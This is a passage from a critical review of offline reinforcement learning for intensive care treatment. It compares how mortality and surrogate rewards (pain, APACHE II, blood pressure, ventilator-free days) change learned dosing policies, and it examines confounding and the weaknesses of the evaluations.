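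A much larger 2025 study in *JAMA* examined vasopressin, a second vasopressor for septic shock. Its learned rule would have started vasopressin in more patients, and earlier, than clinicians did. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). Death in hospital is a true outcome, but the study was retrospective, and even after adjustment for differences between patients, its estimate has the same weakness as other comparisons based on agreement. VentPilot's results for ventilator-free days are also retrospective associations.

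*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how advice affects critical care physicians. Experts rated the possible treatments for each case, and the study compared how often physicians reached the best-rated one by choosing a plan the system had mentioned, a neighbouring plan or a different one. This comparison is useful because physicians do not simply accept or reject advice, so the policy patients experience differs from the one the algorithm learned. But expert ratings measure how other clinicians judge the decisions, not survival or a physiological surrogate.

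None of these studies randomly assigned patients to a learned policy and showed that more of them survived. Such a trial would need about 8,000 patients per group to detect a 2-percentage-point fall in mortality. Smaller trials could use days free of organ support as the main outcome and monitor deaths for safety, provided their results aren't presented as proof of better survival.

### Warning signs

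Readers should be sceptical of a learned policy when a study has any of these features:

- **It reports only the return.** There is no separate estimate of mortality or of any other outcome that matters to patients.
- **It omits the effective sample size.** A large database may contain almost no one who was treated as the policy recommends.
- **The benefit is implausibly large.** Converting the estimated value into mortality often makes this obvious.
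- **A bad policy scores well.** Random doses or no treatment come close to clinicians' results.
- **The advice is unstable.** Recommendations change substantially with a new random start or a small change in the weights.
- **The policy reacts in the wrong direction.** Researchers can change one measurement, keep the rest of the record fixed and see how the recommended dose changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) used an audit of this kind and found a policy that lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. Higher lactate does not always call for more vasopressor, but clinicians should examine such a pattern before anyone uses the policy.

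## What studies found when they compared the rewards

Only a few studies have trained policies on the same records with different rewards. Some researchers added mortality to a surrogate reward to see whether the policy became safer, while others added a surrogate to a mortality reward to see whether the algorithm learned more from the same patients. None of the policies were used to treat patients, so each result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the policies.

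### Adding mortality to a pain reward

Romero-Hernández and Camara ran the most direct test of whether adding a penalty for death makes a surrogate reward safer. They trained two policies with the same learning method on the same 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults. Both policies chose hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine). One reward penalised only reported pain, and the other also penalised death up to 30 days after discharge. None of the earlier sedation studies they reviewed had included survival in the reward.

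They tested both policies on the fifth of the stays held out of training. For each stay, they scored how closely the clinicians' doses matched the policy's, with 1 meaning identical doses. The score averages over four drugs and divides each difference by the largest recorded dose, so it stays high even when one drug differs a lot. If a patient received half the maximum dose of propofol throughout and the policy recommended none, the score would still be 0.875 if the other three drugs matched.

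| | Pain-only policy | Pain-and-mortality policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between agreement and death | +0.119 | −0.316 |
| Correlation between agreement and total pain | negative | more strongly negative |
| Opioid doses for patients with more other illnesses, relative to clinicians' | higher | lower |
| Propofol doses for the same patients, relative to clinicians' | lower | higher |

At face value, adding mortality to the reward changed the policy from harmful to protective without reducing pain relief. For one very ill patient in the test data, the pain-and-mortality policy mostly recommended lower opioid doses than the pain-only policy or the clinicians did. This change is clinically plausible because opioids can suppress breathing, and guidelines advise caution with them in frail patients.

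However, the correlations are modest. Agreement accounts for about 1% of the variation in death (by rank) for the pain-only policy and 10% for the other policy.

### How confounding could produce the same result

These correlations could arise even if none of the drugs affected survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara found that the pain-only policy reinforced the doses that patients with many other illnesses typically received, while the pain-and-mortality policy moved away from those doses as the number of illnesses rose. Patients whose treatment resembled the pain-only policy were therefore likely to be sicker to begin with.

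Suppose 100 patients have few other illnesses and a 10% risk of death, while another 100 have many other illnesses and a 30% risk. Suppose also that the drugs make no difference to either group.

| Policy | Close agreement, few illnesses | Close agreement, many illnesses | Mortality with close agreement | Mortality without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain only | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 22% | 18% |
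| Pain and mortality | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 14% | 26% |

One policy looks dangerous and the other looks protective, although following either would save or cost no lives.

Training on mortality can by itself make agreement with the policy correlate with survival in the test data, because the algorithm learns to avoid doses that clinicians gave mostly to patients who were likely to die.

End-of-life care may contribute, since teams that withdraw life support often give opioids to keep the patient comfortable. A policy that learns to avoid those doses could leave dying patients in pain.

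Neither policy was given diagnoses, so both must have inferred how ill patients were from their measurements and earlier treatment. The network that summarised this history was trained partly to predict death, which would have made high-risk patients easier to recognise.

Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list this confounding among the study's limitations. They plan to estimate the policies' effects with off-policy evaluation. A simpler first step would be to compare agreement and mortality among patients with similar levels of other illness, which they have already scored for each patient. If the two correlations moved close to zero, severity would be the likely explanation.

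### Adding a severity score to mortality

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a surrogate to a mortality reward. Their system, DeepVent, chooses the volume of each breath, the pressure left in the lungs between breaths and the oxygen concentration during the first 72 hours on a ventilator. The basic reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not. A second version adds the change in a shortened APACHE II score, which measures how far nine measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, are from normal. They removed oxygen concentration and breathing rate from the score so that the reward would not directly favour particular ventilator settings.

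They used fitted Q-evaluation to score both policies on 90-day survival alone. The comparison is unusually fair because it estimates the same true outcome for both. The right-hand column gives the values as survival rates, assuming no discounting.

| Policy | Estimated value | Implied survival |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 | 75.1% |
| Network trained to copy physicians | 0.572 | 78.6% |
| DeepVent, mortality only | 0.729 | 86.5% |
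| DeepVent, mortality and APACHE II | 0.743 | 87.2% |

Adding the surrogate raised estimated survival by 0.7 percentage points. A trial would need more than 36,000 patients per group to detect a difference that small. The evaluation's error is probably larger than this difference, because the network that copied physicians scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the physicians did. An improvement five times as large as the surrogate's is hard to believe, although a copy might do slightly better by avoiding occasional mistakes. It is also hard to believe that better ventilator settings would prevent nearly half of all deaths.

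Another problem with the printed reward is that it adds points when the APACHE II score rises, although a higher score means a sicker patient. This may be a misprint. If the code has the same sign, the surrogate rewarded deterioration and estimated survival still rose, which would be a strong reason to distrust the evaluation.

Kondrup and colleagues trained their policies with a discount factor of γ = 0.75, so at the first of 18 decisions the 2-point difference between survival and death counted for only 0.015 points. The severity score therefore dominated early decisions in the version that included it. The published values must come from a discount factor closer to 1, since with 0.75 no 18-step stay could score above 0.01.

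Changing the algorithm had a much more visible effect than changing the reward. A standard algorithm without CQL's conservative penalty often recommended breaths of more than 15 mL per kg of ideal body weight, a size that physicians rarely used and that research has linked to lung injury and death. DeepVent, which uses CQL, mostly recommended 5 to 7.5 mL per kg. For avoiding extreme settings, the conservative method would therefore help more than the severity score.

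### Adding blood pressure to mortality

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) made a similar comparison for sepsis, using 20,496 stays and a 750-state model like the AI Clinician's. One reward was +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death. The other also subtracted one point for each mmHg that mean arterial pressure was below 65, so a pressure of 58 reduced the reward by 7 points at that step.

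The estimates come from weighted importance sampling, and each is a cautious one, the lower end of a 95% confidence range. The estimate was 86.01 for the policy with mortality alone as its reward and 88.64 for the policy with the added blood pressure penalty. Each policy was scored on its own reward. Such scores normally can't be compared, but these can because the blood pressure term only subtracts points, so the second policy's score on survival alone must be at least 88.64. The difference corresponds to at least 1.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring discounting.

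The better test score of the policy trained with a blood pressure penalty doesn't show that the penalty helps. The researchers solved both models exactly, and the models differed only in their rewards. Within the estimated model, no policy can have better survival than the one trained on survival alone, so if another policy does better on the test patients, either the model or the evaluation is wrong. The penalty might have helped by steering the policy away from doses that looked good by chance, which is the best argument for adding a surrogate. But random error in the evaluation could also produce a difference of this size. The scores imply mortality of 6–7% for the learned policies and about 22% for clinicians, an implausibly large improvement.

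The policies' recommendations are more informative. For patients whose pressure was at or below 65 mmHg, the blood pressure penalty changed the balance between the two treatments:

| Recommended treatment | Mortality only | Mortality and blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor at 0.08–0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor above 0.20 µg/kg/min | 21.2% | 36.7% |

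Although the reward still included survival, the policy moved towards high doses of vasopressors, the drugs that act most directly on the rewarded measurement, blood pressure. Drudi and colleagues suggest that aggressive vasopressor doses may be desirable because this policy had the higher score. But one would also expect higher doses from a policy that improved blood pressure without otherwise helping patients. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to know whether patients' organs recovered better or only their blood pressure improved.

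This study handles decisions to withdraw treatment better than most. The researchers excluded patients whose vasopressors had apparently been stopped because they were not recovering. These were patients who had received vasopressors earlier, got none in the last 24 hours of data and died within a day of the data ending.

### Replacing mortality with ventilator-free days

The IntelliLung comparison by Yousuf and colleagues, based on 12,572 ventilated patients, seems to count against including mortality in a composite reward. The correlation between Q-values and safe measurements was only 0.04 when the reward included mortality, and rose to 0.37 when ventilator-free days replaced it.

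A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is worse. If safe measurements have little to do with survival in these patients, Q-values that correctly predict survival will be nearly unrelated to those measurements. When mortality was the only reward, the correlation was −0.04, which fits this explanation. The chosen ranges may partly explain the low correlation. Oxygen saturation counts as safe only between 88% and 96%, so a patient at 98% scores as out of range. Three of the seven measurements concern oxygen, and together they carry half the weight.

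The correlation of 0.37 is no better as evidence for ventilator-free days. Yousuf and colleagues note that it is similar to the correlation without any reward for ventilator-free days. The Q-values may have followed the safe-range reward because the ventilator-free-days term was too weak to change them much.

Both rewards in the comparison include mortality, since ventilator-free days also count deaths on the ventilator. The comparison also provides little evidence about DeepVent's composite reward, which used ±1 for survival and death instead of ±100.

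### Using mortality only to judge the policy

*medR* uses a language model to write a training reward based on physiology, with a penalty for higher doses, and uses mortality only to evaluate candidate rewards. It argues that an algorithm rewarded only for survival will wrongly credit whatever treatment happened to precede recovery.

The researchers tested the idea on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 receiving dialysis. The table gives the weighted importance sampling scores, where higher (less negative) is better.

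| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Surrogates alone | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Composite | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR* | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |
| No training (clinicians' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |

In sepsis, rewarding surrogates alone did far better than rewarding mortality alone and somewhat better than the composite reward. In dialysis, the policy trained on surrogates alone scored worst of the four learned policies, but the results are too uncertain to rank them. The 95% interval for mortality alone, −51.3 to −17.4, overlaps all the others.

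The sepsis result doesn't isolate the effect of mortality, because the surrogate reward and the composite came from different earlier studies. The ventilation and dialysis comparisons are fairer, because their composites added mortality to the same surrogates that the surrogate-only policies used. The scores improved by 0.7 points in ventilation and 3.4 in dialysis, both well within the uncertainty, so adding mortality neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt.

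*medR* attributes the composites' low scores in ventilation and dialysis to reward hacking, in which the policy keeps patients stable without helping them recover, but the results in the table don't support this. In ventilation, the composite scored slightly better than either of its parts, and in dialysis it was within a point of the best result.

### A score written by a language model

All of these scores come from a reward written by the language model DeepSeek-R1, and none of them measures deaths. Using one reward put every policy on the same scale, but it favours policies that aim to improve the measurements it includes. A policy trained on survival would score badly if it saved lives without improving those measurements.

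Another concern is that the table may mostly show which policies gave less treatment. In *medR*'s own template, hourly changes in a health score between 0 and 1 largely cancel over a stay, so they can add or subtract only a point or two in total, while the penalty for drugs keeps accumulating. If DeepSeek's reward followed the same template, a total of −45 would come almost entirely from the drug penalty. That would also explain why clinicians, who had to treat real patients, came last in all three tasks.

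The reported 77% improvement over clinicians in sepsis has no clinical meaning, because it is a percentage of a score with an arbitrary zero point and can't be converted into lives saved.

The other main evidence against training on mortality alone is how often each policy agreed with clinicians. Among sepsis patients who survived, the mortality policy chose the same dose as clinicians 25.4% of the time, compared with 27.5% for both the surrogate and composite policies. The difference is small, and interpreting it would also require the agreement rates for patients who died, since a policy that matches clinicians equally often in both groups has not learned what helped the survivors.

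Mortality still influences the reward indirectly. The *medR* pipeline gives the language model each measurement's correlation with mortality, then ranks candidate rewards partly by how well they track a measure that combines survival with a stable SOFA score. As printed, this measure credits hours when SOFA stays close to its admission value, so a patient who improves from 10 to 4 would get no credit for the hours spent at 4.

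*medR* also criticises earlier composites for giving survival too much weight and choosing their weights without a systematic reason, citing *Reinforcement Learning with Balanced Clinical Reward for Sepsis Treatment*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhilin Lu and colleagues. The sepsis composite in the table comes from a different study, so its score is not evidence for or against the balanced reward.

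### Long-term rewards and unstable policies

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) provides better support for the idea that long-term outcomes are hard to learn from. Lu and colleagues trained sepsis policies on data from 7,956 patients, changing one design choice at a time. Their short-term reward was the hourly change in predicted risk of death within 30 days. Their long-term rewards combined survival time and the SOFA score at the end of the stay in different proportions.

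All the long-term rewards led to more frequent high doses of fluid. With one setting that weighted survival time heavily, the policy recommended the largest fluid dose 40% of the time. The policies also varied more between training runs with different random starts. Their estimated values were similar even when they recommended very different treatments, so training had not identified the best treatment.

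Part of the difference may come from how Lu and colleagues selected the policies. They trained five versions of the policy with each reward. For the short-term reward, they kept the version with the best off-policy estimate. Off-policy estimation was not feasible for the long-term rewards, so they chose by Q-value, which tends to favour policies whose values are overestimated. They also could not determine which policy would have been best for patients.

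Other design choices mattered just as much:

- Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state raised average recommended doses by 1.6 to 1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluids.
- Using 4-hour steps instead of 1-hour steps made the policy recommend vasopressors 40% more often and reduced treatment with fluid alone by 34%.
- Replacing one common type of network with another, similar one made the policy recommend fluids more often.

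Information about earlier fluid matters because a patient who has already received several litres is less likely to benefit from more and more likely to be harmed by it. Without this information, the algorithm can't learn when to stop giving fluid. The effect of changing the network has no such clear explanation, which makes it more worrying.

This instability weakens the evidence from any study that trains only one policy with each reward. Romero-Hernández and Camara compared two such policies, so the random start of training could explain some of the difference between them.

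The short-term reward did not produce sensible policies either. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, its policy was several times more likely than physicians to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, who often received the highest doses from physicians, it rarely recommended them.

### Goals, learning signals and yardsticks

The strongest argument for including mortality in the reward is that no surrogate captures every way a treatment can kill. An algorithm rewarded only for less pain never learns that a dose tended to precede death, especially if the death came after discharge. Noise is a good reason not to rely on mortality alone, but not a reason to leave it out of a composite reward. In the two comparisons where *medR* changed only the mortality term, including it did not detectably worsen the results.

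There is also a good argument for reserving mortality for evaluation, though it isn't the one that *medR* emphasises. *medR* objects that a later death introduces hindsight, because the clinician couldn't have known about it when choosing the dose. But every reward uses later information, including a fall in lactate over the next four hours, and this is a problem only if the policy has access to that information when it makes a recommendation.

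Confounding is a better reason to train a policy on a surrogate and test it on mortality. If a policy trained on mortality learns to avoid opioids only because sicker patients received them, testing it on similar records will repeat the error. A policy trained on a surrogate was not fitted to those deaths, so its mortality estimate is a more independent check. Severity of illness can still bias the estimate for any policy.

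Much of the apparent disagreement is about goals. Yousuf and colleagues want patients off the ventilator sooner, and Romero-Hernández and Camara want less pain as well as fewer deaths, though both groups still consider survival important. *medR* calls mortality the ultimate outcome, so it shares the goal of the AI Clinician's developers but differs on how to train a policy to achieve it. Experiments can show which reward leads to fewer deaths, but not how much pain relief is worth.

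So far they have not, mainly because the studies used such different yardsticks:

| Study | Change in the reward | How researchers compared the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Hernández and Camara | Added mortality to pain | Association between agreement and recorded deaths |
| Kondrup and colleagues | Added APACHE II to mortality | Estimated 90-day survival |
| Drudi and colleagues | Added blood pressure to mortality | Estimated return on each policy's own reward |
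| Yousuf and colleagues | Replaced mortality with ventilator-free days | Correlation of Q-values with safe measurements |
| *medR* | Several, including removing mortality | Estimated return on a language model's reward |
| Lu and colleagues | Replaced short-term risk with long-term outcomes | Recommended doses |

A policy that looks best on one reward may look mediocre on another that is just as reasonable. Roggeveen and colleagues trained 138,240 ventilator policies, of which 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation. When they varied the reward used for scoring, 44% of those turned out to be suboptimal.

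### Which findings hold up

The most reliable finding is that the reward can change which treatments a policy recommends. This finding doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened to patients. Adding a blood pressure penalty shifted recommendations from fluids to high-dose vasopressors, and adding mortality to a pain reward reduced the opioids recommended for the sickest patients. Random variation between training runs could explain part of the reduction in opioids. It is less likely to explain the shift to vasopressors, because the researchers solved those models exactly.

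Including mortality in the reward is not enough to show that mortality affects the policy's decisions. In DeepVent, survival had almost no influence on early decisions because of heavy discounting.

There is little evidence that adding a surrogate to a mortality reward saves more lives. The estimated gains were about one percentage point, smaller than the likely errors in the evaluations. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues compared sepsis rewards, departing from a policy's recommended doses had the same association with death whether the policy learned from mortality alone or from mortality with SOFA and lactate.

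No one has shown that adding mortality to a surrogate reward prevents deaths. The pain study gives good reason to distrust policies trained without a mortality term, but confounding could explain its main result. A more convincing study would train at least ten policies with each reward, changing only the mortality term, and estimate deaths for all of them in the same held-out patients. It would repeat the comparison after adjusting for patients' initial risk, and include policies trained on random rewards. If those policies did just as well, the patient records could not show whether the mortality term prevents deaths, and the next step would be a simulator or a trial.
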